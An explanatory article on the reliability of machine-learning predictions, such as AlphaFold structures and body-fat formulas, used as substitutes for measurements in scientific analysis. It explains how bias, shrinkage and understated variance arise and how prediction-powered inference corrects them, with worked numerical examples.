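# Reliability of machine-learning predictions as substitutes for measurement in science

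## What does it mean to use a prediction in place of a measurement?

Machine-learning models now predict many quantities that scientists once had to measure, such as the shape of a protein, the activity of a gene, the biomass of a forest or the wealth of a village. Such a model learns from cases that have both a measured value and an observation that is easier to obtain, such as a genetic sequence or a satellite image. It then predicts the value for cases that have only the observation. Researchers often analyze these predictions as though they were measurements. Whether their conclusions hold depends partly on how large the prediction errors are and partly on how the researchers use the predictions.

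Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether the proteins of heat-loving bacteria are more compact than those of related species. It needs several thousand protein structures, of which other scientists have determined a few dozen by experiment and deposited them in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures. For the rest, the laboratory downloads predictions from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that computes a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The laboratory then calculates the compactness of every structure, compares the two groups of species and reports a difference with a margin of error. The standard formula for that margin treats every structure as measured.

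### Why researchers substitute

The laboratory has little choice but to use a prediction, because most proteins have no experimental structure. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, run by Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), offered over 260 million predicted structures in September 2026. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) held 254,186 experimental structures in June 2026, according to *PDB Data Distribution by Experimental Method and Molecular Type*, a count by RCSB PDB, the archive's US data centre. X-ray crystallography produced 204,327 of them, electron microscopy 34,316 and nuclear magnetic resonance 14,761. That makes about a thousand predictions for each experimental structure. The gap in the number of proteins covered is wider still, because the PDB holds many structures of some heavily studied proteins.

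Money and time explain most of the gap. RCSB PDB's *Impact* page assumes an average of US$100,000 to regenerate one experimental structure, which puts the replacement cost of the archive above US$20 billion. The average is a round figure, and costs vary widely. In slides from 2016, the structural biologist Helen Berman gave a range from US$50,000 to more than US$250,000. *Prediction-based inference for large-scale scientific inquiry*, a University of Toronto project description by the statistician Jessica Gronsbell, compares months of experimental work with seconds for an AlphaFold prediction. By 2022 *ColabFold*, a free program that speeds up the calculation, could predict close to 1,000 structures a day on a server with a single graphics processor.

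Complexes, in which two or more proteins bind to each other, take longer to predict. EMBL's March 2026 press release, *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, gives figures of 30 million predicted complexes and about 17 million GPU hours to recreate the data. If those hours cover all 30 million complexes, each took a little over half a GPU hour on average. Experiments are much slower. The PDB released 17,589 new structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. At that rate, it would need almost 15,000 years to reach the present size of the AlphaFold database.

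*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues, 2024) gives two main reasons for analysing predicted outcomes. Either the measured values are impossible or too expensive to get, or researchers have some and want more statistical power (a better chance of detecting a real effect). Sometimes measurement is impossible because the opportunity has passed. For example, the main US health survey stopped scanning participants for body fat during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the missed scans can't be done now.

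The practice extends beyond protein science. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the same work, lists fifty applications in nine fields in which a predicted variable can be used in a later analysis.

| Field | Applications | An example from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | Chromosomal abnormalities, from images of chromosomes |
| Genomics and related fields | 14 | Gene activity, from genetic variants |
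| Politics | 7 | A voter's race, from the surname |
| Demography | 4 | Cause of death, from interviews with caregivers |
| Economics | 4 | Shipping containers in port, from satellite images |
| Environment | 2 | Weather, from past weather records |
| Sociology | 2 | How safe a street feels, from photographs |
| Engineering | 1 | Machine faults, from 22 sensor readings |
| Public health | 1 | Exposure to fine dust, from people's movements |

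In about twenty of the fifty examples, the later analysis estimates regression coefficients, which express how much one variable changes with another. The examples are illustrations, not a random sample of the literature, so they show the breadth of the practice but cannot be used to estimate what share of published studies substitute predictions, or how many of those correct for it. The list also uses a broad definition of "prediction" that includes some results from ordinary linear regression and a few wholly synthetic patient records.

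### Three uses of a prediction

A scientist can treat a prediction as a hypothesis to test, as a single value that informs a decision, or as data in a statistical analysis. The same set of predictions can be good enough for one of these uses but not for another. The 2026 extension of the AlphaFold database to protein complexes is a convenient example because its developers published the error rates.

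In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues tried to separate trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions of homodimers, which are complexes of two identical proteins. They had the model predict a pair for each of 1,968 proteins that form homodimers according to the Protein Data Bank (PDB) and 2,211 that the PDB records as single molecules, then looked for a confidence score that distinguished the two groups. At the cutoff they chose, 86% of the pairs that passed were real, and 66% of all the real pairs passed.

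These are good odds for a biologist looking for hypotheses. Han and colleagues say that models of this kind can generate "strong initial hypotheses". A biologist who tests the passing pairs in the lab will waste about one experiment in seven, or more if real pairs are rarer among the candidates than they were in the test set. Because the experiments will reveal the errors, the predictions only have to be better than other ways of choosing what to test next.

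A decision based on a prediction has no such safeguard. Suppose a company drops a drug target because the predicted pair fell below the cutoff. The test misses a third of real pairs, and if this is one of them, no later experiment will reveal the mistake. The company needs to know the probability of error for this particular protein and the consequences of wrongly dropping or keeping it. An average error rate over thousands of other proteins is a poor substitute, especially if this protein is unusual.

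A third researcher might use the predictions as data to estimate what share of proteins form homodimers. The true share in the test set is 47%. The published error rates imply that about 1,500 of the 4,179 proteins passed the cutoff, so counting predicted pairs would give 36%. Individual predictions matter little for this estimate. False pairs and missed pairs cancel out if they are equally numerous, so a model that makes many mistakes could still give the right share. But if most of the mistakes fall in one group of species, even a small number could distort a comparison with another group. Researchers who use predictions statistically therefore need to know how the errors are distributed, which an accuracy figure does not show.

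This is one reason to read published accuracy scores narrowly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score at best measures how a model performs on one evaluation dataset and one learning problem, and that any broader scientific inference needs further assumptions. Those assumptions, and the evidence that would support them, differ among the three uses.

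### Are instruments any different?

A serious objection to treating predictions as a special case is that no instrument measures nature directly. A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column of liquid, and we use physical theory to convert that length into a temperature. A crystallographer records how a crystal scatters X-rays, then builds a model of atoms that would scatter them that way. For more than nine in ten new crystal structures, the modeling starts from an earlier structure or a computed one. If "measured" structures are also inferred through a model, singling out AlphaFold's may seem arbitrary.

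A measured value is only the value that the best available direct method gives, and it has errors of its own. But a crystallographer's model of a protein has to fit data from that protein, and others can check the fit for the 194,485 PDB entries that include the diffraction data. For a protein that no one has crystallised, AlphaFold bases its prediction on the protein's sequence, related sequences and patterns in the structures of other proteins. Good instruments also have calibration, a known error range and stable conditions of use, and learned models have these to very different degrees.

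Calibration means comparing readings with reference values across the range in which people will use the instrument. Han and colleagues calibrated their cutoffs for homodimers against reference structures released after September 2021, to limit overlap with the model's training data. They then applied the same cutoffs to 7.6 million candidate heterodimers, pairs of two different proteins, and 56,956 passed. Pairs passed more often when the two proteins were similar in length and sequence, and so resembled homodimers. The team concluded that the cutoffs needed further calibration for heterodimers and labelled the results only "tentatively" high-confidence.

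A known error range shows how far a reading may lie from the truth. Unlike many models, AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. But this score is itself an output of the model, and it can serve as an error range only after someone has compared it with measurements.

Stable conditions are the hardest of the three to secure. The maker of a thermometer knows which physical process links the mercury to the temperature, and therefore roughly when that link will fail. Žliobaitė (2026) points out in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that in a learned model, the training data and the method's built-in tendencies determine the link implicitly, and that models that are not equivalent can pass the same accuracy test. Žliobaitė proposes evaluating "measurement stability" separately from predictive accuracy. For example, two models might estimate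 the wealth of villages from satellite images equally well, one mainly from roofing material and the other from lights at night. Once a government connects every village to the grid, the models will disagree, and we won't be able to tell from the old test scores which to believe.

*The predictive reframing of machine learning applications* (2022), a philosophical paper that also uses poverty as its example, argues that recasting a measurement problem as a prediction task changes its main aim. The modeller aims to reproduce the survey figure, and succeeding at that can draw attention away from whether the output tracks actual poverty.

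A stored prediction can go out of date. AlphaFold's makers computed the main database from protein sequences recorded as of April 2021. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) compared its 20,504 full-length human entries with the sequence records of June 2025 and found that 631, about 3%, conflicted. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an update that has since made the database match those records again. By then, though, users had downloaded more than 18,000 archives of whole proteomes (all the proteins of one organism), and the update does not correct those copies.

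### A small example and some vocabulary

Predictions can cause problems even when they don't involve machine learning. Salerno and colleagues note that body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is in effect a prediction of body fat. The reference method for measuring body fat is a low-dose X-ray scan (DXA), which is accurate but costly.

Suppose a health agency wants to know the average body fat percentage of a city's adults. That average is the *estimand*, the population quantity being estimated. The agency scans 100 randomly chosen adults to measure their body fat and also records their height and weight, from which a formula predicts body fat. These adults are the *measured sample*, and each has both a measured value and a prediction. Another 10,000 randomly chosen adults are the *unmeasured sample*, for whom the agency has only height and weight,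 and therefore only a prediction. Suppose also that the true average is 33%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a person from the average) of 8 percentage points.

The usual way to judge the formula is *R-squared*, the share of the variation in measured values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the measured values from their mean)

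A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula does no better than assigning everyone the average. Suppose the formula reaches 0.80, which most researchers would call good.

The agency can use the 100 scans alone to calculate a *confidence interval*, a range that expresses the uncertainty due to sampling. For an average, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × (standard deviation / √n) to either side of the estimate, where n is the number of people. With 100 people, that is about 1.6 points. If the scans average 32.6%, the interval runs from 31.0% to 34.2%, which is wide but contains the true average. *Coverage* is how often the interval contains the true value when the whole procedure is repeated with new samples, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%.

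*Naive substitution* means feeding the 10,000 predictions into the same formula as if they were scans. If the predictions run 1.5 points too low on average and have a standard deviation of 7.3 points, the estimate will be close to 31.5%, and the interval, now only 0.14 points to either side, will run from about 31.4% to 31.6%. This interval excludes the true value by a wide margin. The same would happen in practically every repetition, so the interval's nominal coverage is 95% but its actual coverage is near zero. Adding a million more predictions would narrow the interval without removing the bias. Gronsbell's project description warns that in large datasets, high precision combined with bias can leave scientists more confident in wrong answers.

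The constant shift of 1.5 points barely affects R-squared, which would rise only from 0.80 to about 0.83 if the shift were removed. The agency can detect the shift by comparing the 100 scans with the predictions for the same people, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses such comparisons to correct the estimate.

The simplest case is estimating an average when every prediction is off by the same amount. Salerno and colleagues looked at a harder case with real data from the US health survey. They classified participants as obese or not by DXA scan, by BMI and by waist circumference, and used each classification to estimate how obesity varies with age, sex and race. BMI and waist circumference both correlated strongly with the scans, but the effects estimated from them differed from the scan-based effects in size, sign or both, depending on the subgroup.

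## Why can accurate predictions lead to wrong conclusions?

The health agency's body-fat formula had an R-squared of 0.80, yet its interval missed the true average in practically every repetition. Salerno and colleagues trace all failures of this kind to bias and understated variance, either of which can occur alone. Bias makes the estimate converge on the wrong quantity, no matter how many predictions are used. When variance is understated, the interval is too narrow because the standard formula for calculating it leaves out part of the uncertainty.

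### Bias and understated variance

Even with unlimited data, an analysis of predictions can give the wrong value. The agency's analysis would give the average prediction, 31.5%, but the average it wants is 33%. Salerno and colleagues call this gap "estimator bias". They use "estimation bias" for a different error, in which the result differs from the value the analysis would reach with unlimited data, for example because researchers used the same cases to build and test a prediction rule. More training data tends to reduce estimation bias but does not remove estimator bias.

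For an average, the arithmetic is short:

estimate = true average + b + sampling error

Here b is the average prediction error. Only the sampling error shrinks as predictions are added, in proportion to the square root of their number. The agency's b stays at −1.5 points, so more predictions mean lower coverage:

| Number of predictions | Interval, to either side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 points | 82% |
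| 100 | 1.4 points | 46% |
| 400 | 0.7 points | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | 0% |

Understating variance can lead a study to the wrong conclusion even when the model's predictions are not systematically too high or too low. Suppose a better formula was fitted to 50 people. True body fat scatters around the predictions with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so chance alone would give the formula an average error of roughly 3.3/√50, or half a point, in one direction or the other. An interval of 0.14 points to either side is too narrow to cover that error. The standard calculation omits both the scatter of true values around the predictions and the uncertainty about the formula. Salerno and colleagues compare this to filling each gap in a dataset with a single guess, which statisticians have long known understates uncertainty.

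### Why predictions vary less than the truth

Developers usually train a model to minimize the sum of squared errors. The best prediction under this rule is the average true value among all cases with the same inputs. People of the same height and weight differ in body fat, but a formula that uses only height and weight gives them all the same number, so those differences are missing from the predicted data.

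Write Y for the true value, Ŷ for the prediction and e for the error, so that Y = Ŷ + e. For an ideal predictor, e is uncorrelated with Ŷ. If it were correlated, the developers could reduce the squared error by stretching or compressing the predictions. The variances therefore add up:

Var(Y) = Var(Ŷ) + Var(e)

R-squared is then Var(Ŷ)/Var(Y), and the predictions must vary less than the truth unless they are perfect. To see what happens to extreme values, take the slope of the predictions on the true values:

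Cov(Ŷ, Y)/Var(Y) = Cov(Ŷ, Ŷ + e)/Var(Y) = Var(Ŷ)/Var(Y) = R²

When a true value is one unit above the average, the prediction is typically only R² units above the average. The agency's formula has an R² of 0.83 once its constant shift is removed. A person with 49% body fat, 16 points above the average, will therefore typically get a prediction of about 46%, and a person with 17%, 16 points below the average, will get about 20%.

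This shrinkage doesn't change the average, but it may distort other descriptions of a population, such as the share of people above a cutoff. If body fat follows a bell curve, 6.7% of the city's adults have more than 45% body fat, but only 5.0% of the predictions are that high, which understates the share by about a quarter. In *A Warning about Using Predicted Values to Estimate Descriptive Measures*, Ross, Keil and colleagues (2023) caution against using individual predictions even to describe a population.

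Researchers disagree about whether to call this pull toward the average a bias. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes a neural network that estimates how brightly galaxies shine at different infrared wavelengths. Its average error was negligible, but it underestimated the largest values and overestimated the smallest, most noticeably for dust temperature. The paper calls this regression towards the mean and denies that it is a bias. That is right for someone who has a prediction and wants to know the likely true value. For example, among people with a predicted body fat of 46%, the true average is also 46%. But a researcher comparing groups that really differ needs predictions that preserve the full difference, and these predictions shrink it.

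Noise in a model's inputs has the same effect. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, works through the case of a single input. Noise spreads the observed inputs out sideways without spreading the outcomes, so the fitted line is too flat. If the true inputs have a standard deviation of σ_range and the noise one of σ_x, the fitted slope is on average the true slope multiplied by

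λ = 1 / (1 + (σ_x/σ_range)²)

When the true variation is ten times the noise, λ is 0.99. At three times it is 0.90, and when the two are equal it is 0.50. The astronomer Ting estimates that the noise can easily equal the true variation for a single feature in the spectrum of a distant star. Models that combine many related features lose less, but they still lose around a percent even under very good observing conditions.

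Models still underestimated extreme values when Ting simulated evenly spread inputs with perfect labels. This ruled out two common explanations, that the training data contain too few extremes or that their labels are poor. In the sequel, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), a neural network with over 4,000 parameters followed the same curve as a straight-line fit.

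More training data would not have helped either model. It tends to remove the extra shrinkage caused by a conservative learning method, but not the shrinkage caused by noisy or missing information. Salerno and colleagues list shrinkage under estimation bias, which tends to fade as training data grow, but that description fits only the first kind.

### How an effect of 10 becomes 7.5

Suppose a trial gives a new seed to a random half of 10,000 farms, and the seed raises the average harvest from 50 to 60 bags per hectare. The researchers predict each harvest from satellite images instead of weighing it, and the predictions follow this rule:

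prediction = 10 + 0.75 × true harvest + random error

The average prediction is 47.5 bags without the seed and 55 with it, so the study reports an effect of 7.5 bags instead of 10. If the predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 10 bags, the 95% interval runs from 7.1 to 7.9.

The example rests on three assumptions. The factor of 0.75 must be the same in both groups, the seed must affect the images only through the harvest, and the model must have no data on which farms used the seed. If the model had received that information and learned the correct average for each group, the shrinkage would not have affected the comparison. The second assumption is the most likely to fail. A seed that makes leaves greener without adding grain would seem to work when it does not, and the benefit of a seed that makes each grain heavier might not show in the images.

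If all three assumptions hold, dividing 7.5 by 0.75 recovers the true effect. But the researchers can learn the factor of 0.75 only by weighing some harvests, and the corrections in the next section start from those measurements.

### When the prediction is an explanatory variable

The seed trial used predictions for the outcome, the variable a study is meant to explain. Other studies use them for an explanatory variable, for example to test whether people with higher predicted exposure to fine dust have more asthma. Errors then have almost the opposite effects.

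Suppose first that each person carries a dust meter whose reading equals the true exposure plus random noise. Statisticians call this *classical error*. It flattens the slope by the mechanism Ting describes. The estimated slope equals the true slope multiplied by what *Measurement error in time-series analysis* calls the reliability ratio, the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the readings. If true exposure accounts for three quarters of the variance in the readings, a true slope of 10 comes out as 7.5.

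An ideal prediction has a different kind of error, *Berkson error*, in which the truth equals the prediction plus a remainder that is unrelated to the prediction. It occurs in occupational health studies that assign every worker the average exposure of a job group. A little algebra shows why it is less harmful:

outcome = 10 × true exposure + noise = 10 × predicted exposure + (10 × remainder + noise)

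The remainder is unrelated to the predicted exposure, so it only adds noise, and the slope stays at 10. *Berkson Error* (2026), a post with simulated data, stresses that this independence comes from the way a regression model constructs its predictions. Both kinds of error still reduce the study's power to detect an effect, as *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* points out.

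Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, analyzed linear regressions in which the recorded data are optimal predictions of the true values. The slope is unbiased when such predictions replace the explanatory variable but biased towards zero when they replace the outcome, the reverse of the pattern under classical measurement error.

| | Noise added to the truth (classical) | Error of an ideal prediction (Berkson) |
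|---|---|---|
| In the explanatory variable | Slope shrinks towards zero | Slope unbiased |
| In the outcome | Slope unbiased | Slope shrinks towards zero |

The same predictions, with an R-squared of 0.75, could reduce the estimated effect from 10 to 7.5 in one study and leave it unchanged in another.

The favorable case in the table holds only under conditions that downloaded predictions may not meet. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) states that the prediction error must be unrelated to the outcome once the true exposure is known, and unrelated to every other variable the study adjusts for. To guarantee the second condition, the model that makes the predictions has to include those same variables. A study of dust and asthma that adjusts for income needs exposure predictions from a model that includes income, and a study that adjusts for smoking needs predictions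 from a different model. The paper concludes that no single prediction equation will work for every study, but public databases of predictions are designed for general use.

Other complications make even the direction of the bias hard to predict. When a study's other variables also contain errors, the estimated effect can be too large, too small or of the wrong sign, according to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers research on diet and disease. The results in the table hold for straight-line relationships. In other models, the bias depends on the shape of the relationship and the size of the error, as *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) explains for survival studies.

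### A simulation with ten variables

Salerno and colleagues built a small simulation in which bias and understated variance appear separately and together. The outcome was the sum of ten independent variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plus random noise of the same size. They wanted to estimate how much the outcome rises for each one-unit increase in the first variable, and the true value is 1 by construction.

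They then trained four random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees, on 1,000 cases, giving each forest a different set of variables. They used each forest to predict the outcome for 1,000 new cases and estimated the slope of the predictions on the first variable.

| Variables given to the forest | Highest possible R-squared | Slope (truth: 1) | Naive standard error |
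|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.91 | Close to 1 | 0.095 |
| First and second | 0.18 | Close to 1 | 0.032 |
| Second to tenth | 0.82 | Close to 0 | 0.095 |
| Second and third | 0.18 | Close to 0 | 0.045 |

The slopes are the simulation's results. The other two columns follow from its design if each forest is an ideal predictor, which a real forest only approaches. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. With measured outcomes, the standard error would be 0.100.

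The forest with all ten variables estimated both the slope and its interval well. With only the first two, the slope was still about right but the interval was far too narrow. Predictions made from two variables lack the variation that the other eight and the noise contribute, so they lie close to the fitted line and make the slope look more precise than it is. But the forest learned the slope from training cases that did contain all that variation. If an ordinary linear regression had been used instead, its learned slope would typically have been off by 0.095. Adding the sampling error in the new cases brings the real uncertainty back to 0.100, about three times the reported figure. The 95% interval would then contain the true slope less than half of the time.

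The forest given the second to tenth variables had nearly all the relevant information, but its predictions did not reflect the first variable's effect at all. They depend only on those nine variables, none of which is related to the first. A researcher using these predictions would report a slope of about 0, give or take 0.19, and confidently conclude that the first variable has no influence. The last forest produced the same error, and its interval was also less than half as wide as it should have been.

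Variables in real data are seldom independent, so a model that lacks the variable under study will often capture part of its effect through related variables. The size and sign of the captured effect depend on how the variables are related. For example, people in a strength-training program might lose 2 kilograms of fat and gain 3 kilograms of muscle. A formula based on height and weight would predict that their body fat increased, because they weigh 1 kilogram more, even though they lost fat. The formula could still be accurate across the general population, where most heavy people do have more fat.

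### Errors that differ between groups

If the agency's estimates were 1.5 points too low in every city, the error would cancel out in any comparison between cities. Comparisons go wrong when the error differs between groups. Suppose the formula's estimates are 3 points too high for athletes, who carry more muscle than most people of their weight, and 2 points too low for older adults who have lost muscle. If both groups have the same true average, their average predictions will differ by 5 points, and in a large sample that difference will be highly statistically significant.

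*Domain shift* is a common cause of wrong conclusions. A model learns how its inputs relate to the true values in one population, and researchers then apply it to another where that relation differs. For example, they might take a formula fitted to middle-aged office workers and apply it to people of other ages or occupations. Salerno and colleagues note that domain shift changes the pattern of errors across subpopulations and can weaken real associations or create false ones.

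Errors can also come from the data used to train a model. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) considers a model that predicts who has diabetes. Its training data record whether people have been diagnosed, and some people with the disease have not. If undiagnosed cases are more common in one group, perhaps because its members see doctors less often, the model will learn to predict a lower risk for that group. Testing the model against more diagnosis records would not reveal the error, because those records would miss undiagnosed cases too.

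### Selecting cases by their predicted value

Researchers sometimes use a prediction to choose which cases to study, or hold it constant while they compare other variables. Either practice can create an association between variables that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose smoking and high blood pressure are unrelated in a population, a model predicts heart disease from both, and a researcher studies only patients with a high predicted risk. Smokers can enter this group with moderate blood pressure because smoking has already raised their score, whereas non-smokers need another risk factor, often high blood pressure. Within the group, smokers will have lower blood pressure on average than non-smokers, and someone might conclude that smoking protects against high blood pressure.

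A *collider* is a variable that two others both influence. Conditioning on it can create a false association between those two, called *collider bias*. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) reports that this bias also appears when researchers condition on something the collider influences.

Comparing cases with the same prediction can distort a correlation more than comparing cases with the same true value, because fewer variables determine the prediction. In the ten-variable simulation, the first two variables are unrelated, but their correlation is −0.1 among cases with the same true outcome. It is −1 among cases with the same prediction from an ideal model that uses only those two variables, because one must fall by exactly as much as the other rises.

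In *A Warning About Using Predicted Values From Regression Models for Epidemiologic Inquiry*, Ogburn, Rudolph and colleagues (2021) examined the broader problem of estimating a treatment's effect when the outcome is a prediction. In simulations and observational data, they found that bias can go in any direction, whether or not the treatment has a real effect. This is a reason to doubt the common defense that prediction error only makes results conservative. Attenuation makes results conservative in the seed trial under the assumptions stated there, but other studies cannot rely on this without checking such assumptions.

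### What an accuracy score leaves out

In the simulation, a model with an R-squared of at most 0.18 gave roughly the right slope, while one that could reach 0.82 gave a slope of zero. The less accurate model was better for estimating the slope. Salerno and colleagues write that accuracy can be high in all four of their cases, but the first model used only two of ten equal variables, which cannot account for more than 2/11 (about 0.18) of the variation.

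A study of voters in Florida shows that more accurate classification can produce less accurate estimates. It estimated each racial group's turnout in the 2008 election twice, first using the self-reported race in voter registration records and then using the most probable race given each voter's surname. For white voters, the surname classification was 80% accurate, and estimated turnout was 1.0 percentage point too low. For voters in the category "other", it was 96% accurate, but the estimate was 1.7 points too low, the largest error of the five groups. For Black voters, it was 88% accurate, and the error was only 0.1 points. The estimated gap in turnout between white and Black voters was 2.5 points instead of 3.3.

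The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because, when few voters belong to a category, a method that never assigns anyone to it will be right about nearly everybody. Another score, the AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the AUC for the category "other" was 0.52. But a higher AUC does not guarantee a smaller error. The error for Hispanic voters, who had the highest AUC (0.93), was five times as large as the error for Black voters, whose AUC was 0.85.

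Models with the same accuracy score may produce different biases, because the bias depends on whether a model's errors are related to the variable under study. R-squared is especially insensitive to this bias because most effects of scientific interest account for a small part of the total variation. In the simulation, the first variable accounts for one eleventh of the variation, so the predictions can miss its whole effect while lowering R-squared by only 0.09. Missing an effect that accounts for 1% of the variation can lower R-squared by only 0.01, less than the difference between many competing models. To find out whether the predictions miss an effect, researchers need a measured sample in which they can estimate the effect twice, once from the measured values and once from the predictions.

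## How can a small set of real measurements correct the error?

Researchers can analyze a measured sample twice, once with the real measurements and once with the predictions. The difference between the two estimates shows roughly how far the prediction errors move the answer, so researchers can use it to correct the result from the much larger unmeasured sample. Post-prediction inference, which Wang, McCormick and Leek proposed in 2020, adjusts the predictions before the analysis. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), published in 2023, adjusts the result afterwards and, unlike post-prediction inference, is valid however poor the predictor is.

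### Adjusting the predictions

Motwani and Witten (2023) describe the two steps of post-prediction inference in *Revisiting inference after prediction*. The researcher first uses the measured sample to model how the measured values relate to the predictions, for example with a straight line. In the simplest version, the researcher then multiplies the naive slope, estimated from the predictions, by the slope of that line. If the predictions exaggerate every difference by a quarter, the line has a slope of 0.8, and multiplying by 0.8 removes the exaggeration. In another version, the researcher repeatedly simulates outcomes around the line and analyzes those.

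Post-prediction inference is flawed because its line relates the truth only to the prediction and leaves out the variable under study. In the ten-variable simulation, the forest that lacked the first variable gave a slope of 0 for that variable, although the true slope was 1. For an ideal forest of this kind, the line relating truth to prediction has a slope of exactly 1, so post-prediction inference multiplies 0 by 1 and gets 0 again.

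Motwani and Witten show that the method generally converges on the wrong value. It converges on the right one in special cases, such as when the predictor's inputs include the variable under study and it gives the exact average outcome for every combination of inputs. But naive substitution also gives the right slope in that case.

In their simulations, they kept three prediction models fixed, as a scientist using AlphaFold would, and enlarged the measured and unmeasured samples together. Coverage fell as the samples grew, as with naive substitution. They also repeated the original study's simulation, which had 300 cases in each dataset. The false-positive rate looked correct at that size, as Wang and colleagues had reported, but was too high at other sizes. Salerno and colleagues, who include McCormick and Leek, accept the criticism and mention a later version of the method with weaker assumptions.

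### Adjusting the result

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) leave the individual predictions as they are. For an average, their estimate is

PPI estimate = (average prediction in the unmeasured sample) − (average error in the measured sample)

where the error is the prediction minus the measured value. They call the second term the *rectifier*. If the predictions are too high by b on average, the first term is too high by b, and so on average is the second. Subtraction removes b without any assumption about its size or cause.

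The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add up. With n measured and N unmeasured units, the 95% interval is

PPI estimate ± 1.96 × √( Var(error)/n + Var(prediction)/N )

When N is much larger than n, the first part dominates. The interval from measurements alone has Var(Y)/n under the square root, where Y is the measured value. PPI therefore gives a narrower interval when the errors vary clearly less than the measured values. A constant error has no variance, so it does not widen the interval.

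This correction suits the health agency's body-fat formula because most of the formula's bias is a constant shift. The scans of 100 people averaged 32.6%. Suppose the formula's predictions for the same people average 31.0%, so the rectifier is −1.6 points. The average prediction for the other 10,000 people was 31.5%, and subtracting the rectifier gives a PPI estimate of 33.1%. The errors have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so the interval extends 0.66 points to either side, from 32.4% to 33.8%. It contains the true value of 33% and is less than half as wide as the interval from the scans alone.

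### An example with counts

Suppose ecologists want to know what share of a region's ponds contain a certain frog. A model predicts the frog's presence from sound recordings. For 10,000 ponds they have only recordings, and the model predicts frogs in 30% of them. They also survey 200 randomly chosen ponds in person:

| | Frog present | Frog absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted present | 42 | 20 | 62 |
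| Predicted absent | 10 | 128 | 138 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

In this measured sample, the model predicts frogs in 31% of ponds and the ecologists find them in 26%. False positives make up 10% of all 200 ponds and false negatives 5%.

Naive substitution gives 0.30, with an interval of 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/10,000) = 0.009 to either side. The surveys alone give 0.26 ± 0.061. For PPI, the average error is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the estimate is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. An error is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. Its variance is therefore 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and the interval extends

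1.96 × √(0.1475/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.054

to either side. The model is right about 85% of the ponds, yet PPI narrows the interval only from 0.061 to 0.054. A million more recordings would bring it to 0.053. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the model's error rates, and only more surveys can reduce it.

### Choosing how much weight to give the predictions

Plain PPI can also make an interval wider than measurements alone would. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), a review, gives the condition for an average when the unmeasured sample is very large. PPI narrows the interval only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the truth. This means that when a prediction is one unit higher, the truth must be more than half a unit higher on average. In the pond survey it is about 0.6 units higher, so PPI only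 just helps.

The remedy is to give the predictions a weight, λ, and choose it from the data. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes the aim as relying on the predictions only so far that they never widen the interval. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), who call this *power tuning*, work out the best weight in *PPI++*. For an average, the estimate becomes

(average measured value) + λ × (average prediction, unmeasured sample − average prediction, measured sample)

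A λ of 0 gives the estimate from measurements alone and a λ of 1 gives plain PPI. The difference in brackets is zero on average, because both samples come from the same population, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. Writing Ŷ for the prediction, the variance is

Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, Ŷ)/n + λ² Var(Ŷ) × (1/n + 1/N)

This is a parabola in λ, with its lowest point at

λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / [ Var(Ŷ) × (1 + n/N) ]

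Putting this value back into the variance gives

smallest variance = (Var(Y)/n) × [ 1 − ρ² × N/(N + n) ]

where ρ is the correlation between prediction and truth.

For the ponds, ρ is 0.64 and the best λ is about 0.60. The estimate is 0.26 + 0.60 × (0.30 − 0.31) = 0.254, and the interval narrows to 0.047 on either side. *Effective sample size* is the number of measurements that would give an equally narrow interval without predictions.

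| Method | Estimate | Interval, to either side | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive substitution | 0.30 | 0.009 | Not meaningful, because the interval ignores bias |
| Surveys only | 0.26 | 0.061 | 200 |
| PPI | 0.25 | 0.054 | 254 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.254 | 0.047 | 333 |

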